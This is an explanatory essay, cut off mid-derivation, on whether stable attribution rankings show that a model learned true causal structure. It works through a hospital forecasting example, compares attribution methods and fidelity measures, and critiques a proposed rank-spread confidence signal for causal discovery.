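# Do stable attribution rankings show that a model has learned the true causal structure?

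## Attributions, rankings and causal graphs

An attribution method gives each input of a machine-learning model a number, called its attribution, for how much that input contributed to the model's output or could change it. Sorting the inputs by the size of these numbers produces an attribution ranking. Engineers mostly use such rankings to check a model, for instance to see whether a loan classifier relies on postcode. Scientists also read them as hints about the thing the model predicts, and *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) lists examples from psychology, genetics, epidemiology and drug discovery. For that use, a ranking has to reflect something true about the world as well as about the model.

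Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to forecast tomorrow's asthma admissions from today's inhaler sales at nearby pharmacies, pollen count and temperature. On nearly every day, an attribution method ranks inhaler sales as the most important input. Inhaler sales might cause admissions, if people who treat themselves at home see a doctor too late, or something else might drive both. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) suggest reading this stability, a rank that hardly changes from sample to sample, as confidence that the input is a true cause. Whether that is sensible depends on what "cause" means and what the attribution measured.

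### Seeing a value and setting it

The usual formal tool is a structural causal model. It is a list of equations, one per variable, and each equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes plus some noise that is independent of the other noises. In the notation of *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), each line reads $X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)$, where $PA_i$ are the direct causes and $U_i$ is the noise. For the hospital, suppose the truth looks like this, with every quantity expressed as a deviation from its average:

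- Smoke := noise
- Pollen := noise
- Temperature := noise
- Sales := 2 × Smoke + noise
- Admissions := 3 × Smoke + Pollen + 0.5 × Temperature + noise

Smoke here means wildfire smoke, which the hospital does not measure. As *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains, ":=" replaces the equals sign because each line is a claim about how the system responds to intervention. The fourth line could be solved algebraically for smoke, but that would not mean that selling inhalers causes smoke.

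A causal graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows straight into it, so smoke, pollen and temperature are the parents of admissions. Whether a variable counts as a parent depends on which other variables are included, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). If airway inflammation were added, and pollen affected admissions only through it, pollen would be a more distant ancestor of admissions instead of a parent. Smoke is also a latent confounder, an unmeasured variable that influences two or more measured ones. Inhaler sales have no arrow to admissions.

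Sales are still very useful for forecasting admissions. Suppose smoke and all the noise terms are normally distributed with variance 1. On a day when sales are $s$ above average, smoke is probably high too. The best guess is that smoke is $0.4s$ above average (the covariance of smoke and sales, 2, divided by the variance of sales, 5), so the best guess for admissions is $3 \times 0.4s = 1.2s$ above average.

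Now let the pharmacies force sales to the level $s$ by some promotion that has nothing to do with smoke. This is an intervention. In the model, it replaces the fourth equation with "Sales := $s$" and leaves the other equations alone, which amounts to erasing the arrows that point into sales. Admissions don't budge:

$$E(\text{Admissions} \mid \text{Sales}=s) = 1.2s, \qquad E(\text{Admissions} \mid do(\text{Sales}=s)) = 0.$$

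The *do* marks a value that someone set, as opposed to one that someone merely observed. A randomised trial works by setting values with a coin flip. A forecaster that learns from ordinary records gets only the left-hand quantity, and it would forecast worse if it ignored sales. With all three inputs, the best possible forecast is

$$f = 1.2\,\text{Sales} + 1.0\,\text{Pollen} + 0.5\,\text{Temperature}.$$

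### Three ways to score an input

The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$A_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

which is how fast the output moves when input $i$ moves a little and the other inputs stay put. For the hospital's network the gradients are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5, on every day. Note what moves here: a number on its way into the network. Changing that number is an intervention on the network, and the 1.2 is a correct account of what the network will do. It tells nobody what would happen in town if sales went up.

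A second score multiplies the gradient by the input's own value:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Input times gradient measures how much of the present output comes from input $i$, counting from a baseline where the inputs are zero. This score and the gradient can rank inputs in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, from two investments. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, 10 against 1.05. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, input times gradient ranks the first higher, 105,000 against 10,000. An investor would use the gradient to decide where to put the next dollar and the product to work out where the existing capital came from.

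The disagreement also appears in nonlinear models. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations that swings between two lobes. Near the centre, where $x$ and $y$ are close to zero, a tiny change determines which lobe comes next, and the gradients for $x$ and $y$ are largest. Input times gradient scores $x$ and $y$ near zero there because it multiplies the gradients by values near zero. Over 500 sampled points, the signed gradient scores were almost uncorrelated with those from the input-times-gradient family (between −0.08 and 0.02). Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to at most 0.35. A model's attribution ranking therefore depends on the method used to compute it.

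Layer-wise relevance propagation is a refinement of input times gradient, and it is what Wang and colleagues use. It starts with the output value and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit $k$ splits its share $R_k$ among the units $j$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k, \qquad z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk},$$

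where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of the connection, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Whatever arrives at the input layer is the attribution. Ancona and colleagues proved that this rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the slope of each nonlinear unit gives way to the ratio of its output to its input. For the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero, slope and ratio are the same thing, so relevance and input times gradient coincide. An earlier derivation is in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016).

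That equivalence covers only one of the rules. In the Lorenz experiment, score sizes from a variant that passes back only positive contributions had a correlation of just 0.50 with those from input times gradient, against 0.90 for the rule above with a fairly large $\epsilon$. For transformers, Wang and colleagues also modify the gradient at the attention and normalisation layers, partly to reduce noise. Their theorem about causes concerns gradients, but they rank inputs times modified gradients, treating these scores as a stand-in for the gradients.

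The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Reveal the inputs one at a time in a random order, note how much the prediction changes when input $i$ appears, and average over all orders. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ inputs and $v(S)$ for the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ have their real values,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

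The three scores differ for the product $f = x_1 x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$, where the prediction is 6. The gradients are 3 and 2. Input times gradient gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the prediction. For the Shapley value, with hidden inputs set to zero, whichever input is revealed second gets the whole 6, so each gets 3 on average and the two scores add up to the prediction.

Choosing values to replace the hidden inputs is difficult. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, describe the usual approach of drawing them from their overall distribution, ignoring the visible inputs. The alternative is to draw them from their distribution given the visible inputs. This avoids absurd combinations, but it can credit an input that the model never uses because that input carries information about one the model does use. Exact computation also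 requires every subset of inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra input, so software samples them.

### From scores to ranks

Goldwasser and Hooker argue that people often care more about the order of the features than about their attribution scores. A scientist using a model that predicts disease from genes will follow up on the top few genes, whatever their exact scores.

To get ranks, take one sample, drop the signs, and number the inputs from the smallest attribution to the largest. With three inputs, rank 3 is the most important. Then repeat for other samples and take the mean and the standard deviation of each input's ranks. The standard deviation is the rank spread. The table does this for four days at the hospital, using input times gradient. On day 1, for example, sales were 2.0 above average, so their attribution is 1.2 × 2.0 = 2.4. (Relevance propagation and the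 Shapley value, with overall averages for the hidden inputs, would give the same numbers, since the model is linear.)

| | Inhaler sales | Pollen | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2.4 (rank 3) | 1.0 (rank 2) | −0.4 (rank 1) |
| Day 2 | −1.8 (rank 3) | 0.6 (rank 1) | 1.0 (rank 2) |
| Day 3 | 1.2 (rank 3) | −0.9 (rank 2) | 0.2 (rank 1) |
| Day 4 | 0.6 (rank 2) | 1.4 (rank 3) | −0.3 (rank 1) |
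| Mean rank | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Rank spread | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

For sales, the mean is (3 + 3 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 2.75. The squared distances from that mean add up to 0.75. Divide by 4 and take the square root, and the spread is 0.43. (Some software divides by 3 instead, which gives 0.50.)

Standard deviations of raw attributions are hard to compare between inputs because, as Wang and colleagues found, inputs with larger average scores tend to have larger variance too. In the table, too, sales have the largest standard deviation in raw score, at 0.67 against 0.29 for pollen and 0.31 for temperature, but pollen varies most in rank. However, ranks omit the distances between scores, so sales scoring far above pollen on day 1 counts the same as sales scoring slightly above it on day 3. Temperature also has exactly the same spread in rank as sales, because it is reliably last. A low spread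 could therefore be taken as a sign of importance only alongside a high mean rank.

A ranking is stable if its rank spread is low across a particular set of repetitions. In the table, the repetitions are four days' inputs to a single trained network. Retraining the network from another random seed or collecting a new dataset would give a different spread. Goldwasser and Hooker worry about another kind of repetition, where the same method runs twice on the same prediction and its random sampling alone reorders the inputs.

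Wang and colleagues use a transformer that takes a window of past values of several time series as input and predicts the next value of each, so every series at every lag is a candidate parent. Their small demonstration has five series and two lags, which gives ten candidates per target, ranked from 1 to 10. To build a graph, they average the absolute relevance scores over samples and draw arrows from the $k$ highest-scoring candidates, where the user chooses $k$.

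### What an ideal predictor uses

The hospital's forecaster predicts tomorrow's figures from today's alone. Many datasets have no such time order. Each row is a patient or a survey response, and any column might be a cause or an effect of any other. If such a dataset contains all the relevant variables, an ideal predictor of one variable uses its Markov blanket, which consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, nothing else in the data improves the prediction.

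The causes of an outcome obviously help predict it, and so do its effects, just as wet pavement is evidence of rain. It is less obvious why the other causes of those effects help. Suppose that overtime hours on the ward rise with both admissions and staff absences. Absences have nothing to do with asthma. But high overtime suggests many admissions if everyone came to work, and not if half the staff were absent. So a good predictor that has the overtime figure will also use absences.

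Vowels built a dataset where this is easy to check, with nine variables, known linear equations and 10,000 observations. The target Y has two parents, K and D, and one effect, H, which is half of Y plus a little noise. Since H has no other causes, Y's Markov blanket is K, D and H. Linear regression on all eight candidates gave weight to those three and roughly zero to the rest. X was among the variables with near-zero weight, although it causes Y through D and has a correlation of 0.92 with Y. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, ranked H first even though H is an effect of Y and not a cause. Both the forest's built-in importance scores and its Shapley values gave little to any other variable.

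Time order removes much of this problem. Tomorrow's admissions cannot influence today's figures, so none of a forecaster's inputs are effects of its target, and the Markov blanket shrinks to the target's parents. This is roughly the intuition behind Wang and colleagues' theorem. It also requires that nothing acts within a single time step and that no latent confounder links the target to an input that isn't a parent. Smoke is such a confounder, because it links admissions to inhaler sales. Where arbitrary latent variables are present, Wang and colleagues advise treating the learned structure as a Markov blanket and passing it to an algorithm that can handle latent variables.

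### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

"Faithfulness" is a common term in this literature with two unrelated meanings, and Wang and colleagues use both. In causal discovery, it is the assumption that the only independences among the variables are those the causal graph implies. Suppose that pollen raises admissions directly, but also triggers public warnings that keep people indoors and lower admissions by exactly the same amount. Pollen and admissions would then be uncorrelated, even though pollen affects admissions in two ways. The assumption rules out such coincidences, so a plainer name for it is the *no-cancellation assumption*.

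In work on explaining models, a "faithful" explanation is one that is correct about the model. Wang and colleagues use the word in this sense when they write that in deep transformers "attention no longer faithfully reflects token dependencies". Here, *fidelity* means this property, and *causal correctness* means that a ranking, or the graph someone reads from it, agrees with what causes what in the world. The hospital's gradient ranking has perfect fidelity, since 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5 are the network's real coefficients, but it still puts inhaler sales above pollen.

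## Consistent explanations and correct explanations

The hospital's gradient ranking is stable across days because the gradients never change. It describes the network accurately but is wrong about what causes admissions. A ranking can have one of stability, fidelity and causal correctness without another, because stability compares it with rankings from other days, fidelity compares it with the network, and causal correctness compares it with the actual causes of admissions.

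Stability measures how closely attribution rankings agree with each other across days, training seeds or resampled datasets. Rank spread is calculated without comparing them with the model or the world.

Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the model, so the explanation must imply something that can be tested on the model. A gradient attribution $A_i$ implies that changing input $i$ by a small amount $\delta$, while holding the other inputs fixed, changes the output by about $A_i\delta$.

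A ranking is causally correct for a target if all the inputs that are the target's parents in the causal graph rank above all the other inputs. For some cutoff $k$, the top $k$ inputs are then exactly those parents. A stricter definition could also require the parents' order to match the sizes of their effects, but the hospital's gradient ranking doesn't meet even the weaker definition.

A ranking can be stable and causally correct but useless as an account of the model. Suppose a method ranks inputs in reverse alphabetical order: temperature, pollen, inhaler sales. Its rank spread is zero across days, seeds and datasets. It has no fidelity because it doesn't use the network, and its ranking happens to be the exact reverse of the gradient ranking. But the ranking is causally correct by luck, because it places temperature and pollen, which are parents of admissions, above inhaler sales, which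 are not.

Fidelity doesn't guarantee stability either. Suppose the hospital buys pollen counts from two stations whose readings always agree. One training run might put the whole weight of 1.0 on the first station, and a run from another seed might put it all on the second. The two networks make identical forecasts on such data, and the gradients describe each network exactly. But the first station ranks 3 of 4 in one network and 1 in the other. Its rank therefore has a spread of 1.0 across seeds, although the spread across days is zero in both networks.

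### Randomising the model

Some published attribution methods depend on the model almost as little as a ranking in reverse alphabetical order would. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that give every pixel of an image an attribution and display the attributions as a picture, called a saliency map. They deliberately damaged the model and checked whether the map changed.

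In one test they took Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end. After each step they recomputed the map for the same photograph and measured its rank correlation with the original map. In the other test they trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks do no better than guessing on new images, so their maps ought to differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

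Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU unit, and its maps stayed practically the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training. Someone who checked only whether the maps were consistent would have rated the method highly.

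Input times gradient gave a mixed result, which matters here because Wang and colleagues' relevance scores belong to the same family. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were included, but it stayed high when they were removed. The outline of a bird also remained visible in the unsigned scores after several blocks had been randomised. This is because the size of the score is $|x_i|\cdot|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, and randomising the weights doesn't change $|x_i|$. For example, an untrained linear model might receive temperature as 70 degrees Fahrenheit and pollen as an index near 1. If its two weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, temperature gets the larger score 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues also rank absolute scores, but they first rescale every series to mean zero and standard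 deviation one, which removes most of this advantage once they average over samples.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, and found low similarity between the maps before and after the model's weights were randomised. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That goes too far. I think it is safer to conclude, as is usual, only that the maps depend on the weights somehow, because a method that scrambled the weights into arbitrary scores would also pass.

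An untrained model can also pass these tests. A linear model $f = w \cdot x$ with random weights has gradient $w$ at every input. Its gradient ranking depends only on those random weights, yet it has perfect fidelity, zero spread across inputs, and changes whenever the weights change.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this worry well beyond saliency maps. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions, because the analysis made no correction for running many tests at once. The paper lists similar results for neural networks, where several families of methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its remedy is to apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network and count how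 many do at least as well as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $T$ is any measure of the explanation's success. With 20 copies the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's experiments are only indirect evidence about attributions because they test probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies, since much of the information is already in the words and survives random layers. The same comparison would work for rank spread. If randomised copies give equally stable rankings, the stability does not come from training.

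### A study that measured stability and fidelity separately

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, ran both kinds of check on a model that predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. The model is a sum of up to 300 small decision trees and has 13 inputs, including the question's difficulty, the student's earlier accuracy on the same skill and the time since the last practice. The inputs are ranked by their average absolute Shapley values. The data come from the tutoring platform ASSISTments, with 18,022 students in a 2012 dataset and 2,062 in a 2009 one.

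The researchers measured stability by training on five random splits of the students for each of three seeds. The average rank correlations across splits, seeds and two ways of filling in hidden inputs were between 0.989 and 1.000. In both datasets, question difficulty ranked first and earlier accuracy on the skill ranked second. The splits overlap, as the researchers acknowledge, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples of students.

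To measure fidelity, they deleted the top-ranked inputs, retrained the model, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from deleting the same number of inputs at random. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Inputs deleted | 2012, top-ranked | 2012, random | 2009, top-ranked | 2009, random |
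|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.762 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.710 |

Deleting top-ranked inputs did more damage at every size tested. Two other importance rankings performed about as well as the Shapley ranking, so the result supports sensible rankings in general. Because the model is retrained after deletion, the test measures how much useful information is lost with an input, which is related to what the original model used but isn't the same thing. If the hospital deleted one of its two identical pollen stations and retrained, accuracy would not drop, even if the original network had relied entirely on that station.

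Padi and colleagues conclude that the top inputs influence the model's predictions, but that neither check shows that these inputs cause student performance. For example, a student's earlier accuracy probably predicts the next answer because both depend on what the student knows, and editing the record to show perfect accuracy would not teach the student anything.

Duplicated answers in their 2009 data created a worse case. The original release repeated an answer once for every skill that the question involved, with the same right-or-wrong label on each copy. As a result, the input "accuracy over the last ten interactions" often included the answer that the model was supposed to predict. That input ranked first of thirteen, with an average attribution of 1.384. After the team removed the duplicates, it fell to fifth, at 0.213. The first ranking may well have been right about the first model,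 since the leaked answers would have helped it predict. More splits would not have helped, because every split came from the data with duplicates. The team withdrew its earlier finding that the two datasets had sharply different rankings, along with any advice about spaced review based on it.

### Measures of fidelity can disagree

Deleting and retraining is only one way to check fidelity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several measures that leave the model fixed, among them these three:

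- Infidelity perturbs the input, uses the attributions to predict the change in the model's score, and averages the squared error. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency keeps only the top-ranked inputs and records how far the score falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the top-ranked inputs and records how far the score falls. Higher is better.

They then construct a model with four on-off inputs for which the measures conflict. The score is 20 with all four on, and switching off one input at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the top-ranked inputs are the first two in the ranking.

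| Attributions | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of every single-input change, but its top two inputs are nearly useless by themselves. The score is 1 with only those two on, compared with 6 with only the last two on. All of these numbers are exact, so there is no measurement error.

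Redundancy causes the same kind of conflict in an even smaller system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is on. Removing one unit doesn't change the output, so that unit seems unimportant. But keeping only that unit also preserves the output, so it seems to explain the network's behavior completely.

These constructed examples prove that the measures can conflict, but they don't show how often they do. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures check different claims, and that which claim matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. For someone inferring causes from a model's sensitivities, the relevant claim is about how the output responds when one input changes. Infidelity with small, single-input perturbations checks that directly. Calling a ranking "faithful" because its top inputs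 suffice for the prediction is a different claim.

### Changing an input and changing the world

Perturbing inputs is therefore a reasonable test of fidelity, provided the perturbed inputs are similar enough to the training data. It also looks much like an intervention. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues shift each of their transformer's inputs by one standard deviation and measure the average effect on the predictions. These effects correlate highly with the attributions. They call the shifts interventions and describe interventions as a gold standard for causal relationships.

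But as with the hospital's gradients, only the model's input changed. The process that generated the data did not run again with the new value. The hospital's forecaster shows how much this matters. Its inputs are normally distributed, with standard deviations of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ for sales and 1 for the others.

| Input | Average absolute input times gradient | Change in forecast when the input rises by one standard deviation | Change in expected admissions when someone raises the real quantity by that much |
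|---|---|---|---|
| Inhaler sales | 2.14 | 2.68 | 0 |
| Pollen | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two columns of numbers must agree perfectly, up to a constant factor. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and normal inputs with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the average absolute attribution is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,|w_i|\sigma_i$, and the perturbation effect has size $|w_i|\sigma_i$. Their correlation is therefore 1 for any weights, including random ones. The last column is the only one that describes the town rather than the forecaster.

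Wang and colleagues found closer agreement on linear data than on nonlinear data, and they connect this with the model learning the causal structure better from linear data. That may be part of the explanation, but a nearly linear forecaster would show close agreement anyway, for the reason just given. The experiment supports their stated conclusion that the extracted graph is consistent with the dependencies the model learned, which is a claim about fidelity to the model.

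The word "interventional" also causes confusion with Shapley values. It names one of the two schemes that Padi and colleagues used, the one that fills in hidden inputs without regard to the visible ones. This scheme, too, changes only the model's input, not the lesson any student receives.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem. A vocabulary test in a language that someone barely speaks may give nearly the same score every time and still be a poor measure of their intelligence. The test is reliable but not valid for measuring intelligence, though it might be valid for placing the same person in a language class.

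Classical test theory, the traditional statistical model of such tests, writes an observed score as $X = T + E$. Here $T$ is the average score a person would get over endless repetitions and $E$ is the error on one occasion. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from $T$:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

The name "true score" is confusing, because $T$ is only a long-run average and its definition does not involve intelligence. For attribution rankings, stability corresponds to reliability, while fidelity and causal correctness are two kinds of validity, for two uses of the same ranking. The gradient ranking is valid for predicting how the hospital's network will respond to a changed input, but not for deciding what to change in town.

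Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and others that applied reliability tests from psychometrics to fidelity measures for saliency maps and found that the measures did not all capture the same notion of fidelity.

Test theory also shows that, if a score's errors are unrelated to the quantity of interest, the score's correlation with that quantity cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.49 caps the correlation at 0.7, but even a score with a reliability of 1 can have any correlation with the quantity, including zero.

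This limit carries over to attributions only when the variation is error, as when random sampling changes a Shapley estimate between two runs on the same prediction. But a nonlinear model may depend on different inputs on different days, as the Lorenz-63 forecaster does near the centre and out on the lobes. A method that ranked the inputs the same way for every sample would misrepresent such a model.

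## Rank variability as a confidence signal

A low rank spread is evidence that a ranking is reliable, in the psychologists' sense. Wang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from it. They treat a candidate that ranks high in sample after sample as a probable true parent, and they call this an uncertainty analysis. Classical causal-discovery algorithms return one graph for a whole dataset, so an analyst who wants to know how far to trust an arrow has to resample the data and rerun the algorithm many times. A trained forecaster produces a new set of attributions for every sample. If agreement between samples could stand in for agreement between datasets, estimating confidence would take almost no extra computation.

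### From forecaster to graph

The procedure has three steps.

1. Rescale every time series to mean zero and standard deviation one, then train a transformer to predict the next value of each series from a window of past values. Training minimises the squared forecast error and has no causal objective.
2. For each target series, rank the past values in the window by relevance within every sample, and take the mean and standard deviation of each candidate's ranks, as in the hospital's four-day table.
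3. Turn the numbers into arrows. A per-target rule keeps the best $k$ candidates for each target. A global rule pools the candidates of all targets and keeps the best $k$ overall. "Best" can mean the highest mean rank, or the highest ratio of mean rank to rank spread, which rewards candidates that are both high and steady.

Computing relevance as an input times a modified gradient takes one backward pass through the network per prediction. It also avoids the stabilising constant $\epsilon$ used in explicit relevance propagation, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out. The value of $\epsilon$ is fairly arbitrary, and it distorts the result most where the denominator is small. Avoiding it is useful for ranking because even a small distortion can reorder two close scores.

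The reason for using ranks is that raw scores with larger averages also vary more. In a linear model with normally distributed inputs this has to happen. An input with weight $w$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an absolute score with

$$\text{mean} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,|w|\sigma \approx 0.80\,|w|\sigma, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,|w|\sigma \approx 0.60\,|w|\sigma.$$

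The raw standard deviation is about 0.76 times the mean for every input, whether or not the input is a parent. It therefore adds no information beyond the mean, and Wang and colleagues are right to want a different measure.

The argument for rank spread is the intuition that "true causal connections should be more stable than false ones". This doesn't follow from the paper's theorem, which identifies a parent by whether its average squared gradient across samples is above zero. A parent whose gradient is zero on nine days out of ten and large on the tenth passes that test, as does one with a steady nonzero gradient.

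### The test on two small datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated datasets, one linear with normally distributed noise and one nonlinear with sigmoid (S-shaped) functions. Each has five series and two lags, giving fifty candidate edges. They set $k$ to 3 for the per-target rule and 15 for the global rule, so both rules select fifteen edges. They present the results as heatmaps with one row per target and one column per candidate, marking the predicted and true edges. True edges had higher mean ranks and lower rank spreads, which the researchers interpret as the model's confidence in those edges.

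The heatmaps print the mean ranks, numbered from 0 to 9 (each target's ten mean ranks add up to 45). Adding 1 puts them on a scale where 10 is the most important. The table gives the mean ranks for the linear dataset, with letters for the five targets and the spread of ranks across samples in brackets.

| Target | Leading candidates: mean rank (spread) | Next candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 (1.5), 8.2 (1.7), 8.0 (1.8) | 4.9 (2.5) |
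| B | 9.0 (1.5), 8.4 (1.7), 7.6 (2.0) | 4.9 (2.4) |
| C | 8.5 (1.8), 8.3 (1.8), 7.9 (1.9), 7.2 (1.9) | 4.5 (2.2) |
| D | 9.2 (1.3), 9.1 (1.3) | 5.2 (2.3) |
| E | 8.8 (1.8), 8.4 (2.0) | 5.2 (2.5) |

The fourteen leading candidates have a lower average spread (1.71) than the other thirty-six (2.29). But no candidate has a mean rank between 5.2 and 7.2, so the mean ranks are enough to separate the candidates into two groups without the spread.

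The nonlinear dataset is harder because its mean ranks run from 9.3 down to 3.5 without a clear gap, and the spreads overlap much more. The candidate with the lowest mean rank in the grid, 3.5, has a spread of 2.2, the same as two candidates with a mean of 8.0. Spread alone would not distinguish these candidates, though nobody proposes using it without the mean.

### Where the reported gain comes from

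In the main text, Wang and colleagues report that using the spread of the ranks helps. When targets have different numbers of parents, they find that the mean and variance of ranks with the global rule give more accurate graphs than the mean of the raw scores with the per-target rule, for both linear and nonlinear data.

That comparison simultaneously replaces raw scores with ranks, adds variance to the mean, and replaces the per-target rule with the global rule. In the appendix, the team observes no advantage from combining mean and variance over using mean ranks alone, with either selection rule. So the gain in the main text must come from the ranks, the global rule, or both.

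The printed averages point to the global rule. In the linear dataset, the per-target rule must find three parents for every target, so it drops target C's fourth candidate, which has a mean rank of 7.2, and adds a third arrow into each of D and E from candidates with means of 5.2. The global rule keeps all fourteen leading candidates and has one arrow left to assign. Its result is better if the leading candidates are the true parents, but it differs from the per-target result by only one arrow of the fifteen. In the nonlinear dataset, choosing by mean rank under the global rule also changes one arrow, replacing a candidate with a mean of 5.7 with one that has a mean of 7.1 and is the fourth-best for its target.

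Under the global rule, the choice of score affects at most one of the fifteen selected edges in each dataset. In the linear dataset, the mean raw score, the mean rank, and the ratio of mean rank to spread all select the same fourteen edges and can differ only in the fifteenth. In the nonlinear dataset, the mean raw score and the mean rank select the same fifteen edges. The ratio replaces one of these, with a mean rank of 5.9 and a spread of 2.9, by another with a mean rank of 5.6 and a spread of 2.5.

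In these two examples, ranking the scores made almost no difference, and adding the spread made almost no further difference. Wang and colleagues say that rank-based measures are less noisy and can outperform raw scores, which may well be true on other data. The raw scores did so well here because each target's ten average scores add up to about 1. The scores were already shares of a total, so candidates of different targets were on a comparable scale before ranking.

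The null result is only weak evidence that rank spread is useless. An extra signal could change the answer only in borderline cases, and two datasets of fifty candidates each contain just a handful of those. Detecting a small benefit would take many simulated graphs.

### What nobody has tested yet

The analysis compares true edges with false ones, but the two groups also differ in mean rank. A fairer test, which Wang and colleagues did not run, would match candidate edges by mean rank and check whether those with less variable ranks are more often true.

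They did not test calibration either, leaving it to future work. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the edges that receive 90% confidence are real. A rank spread of 1.3 is not a probability, and converting it into one would require many graphs with known answers. Someone would then have to check that the conversion still worked for other numbers of candidates, noise levels and networks. It might not, since the spread of a random ranking rises from 2.87 with ten candidates to 28.9 with a hundred.

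I think the biggest omission is a test on data that violate the theorem's assumptions, which is where a user would most need the signal. Both datasets come from simulations that satisfy those assumptions. Wang and colleagues ran separate experiments with latent variables, but they reported the accuracy of the graph, not the rank spread of the false edges. If false edges due to a latent confounder had a high spread, that would count strongly in the method's favour, but the hospital example suggests that their spread need not be high.

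Their appendix also describes an error that a low spread would not reveal. In the nonlinear data, medium-sized scores were more common at the most recent lag than at the earlier one. They conclude that the transformer tends to favour recent time steps even when the true parents lie further back, mostly because of how its attention works. This bias would push up the same candidates across samples, raising their mean ranks without increasing the spread.

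### Rank spread in a linear model

In a linear model, the simplest case, plain gradients are the same for every input, so the rank spread is zero for right and wrong edges alike, as in the hospital example. The ratio of mean rank to spread is then undefined.

The theorem is also about gradients. In an exactly linear model, the gradient is the same for every sample, so all rank variation across samples comes from multiplying the gradient by the input. A transformer trained on linear data is only approximately linear, so its gradients will vary somewhat too. Switching to one of the related methods that Ancona and colleagues analysed would not help, since they all give the same scores in a linear model.

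Take two independent inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, both with a standard normal distribution, and weights 0.8 and 0.3. The first input ranks higher whenever

$$|0.8\,x_1| > |0.3\,x_2|, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \left|\frac{x_2}{x_1}\right| < \frac{0.8}{0.3}.$$

Plotted on a plane, the point $(x_1, x_2)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The probability is therefore just the share of directions that satisfy the condition:

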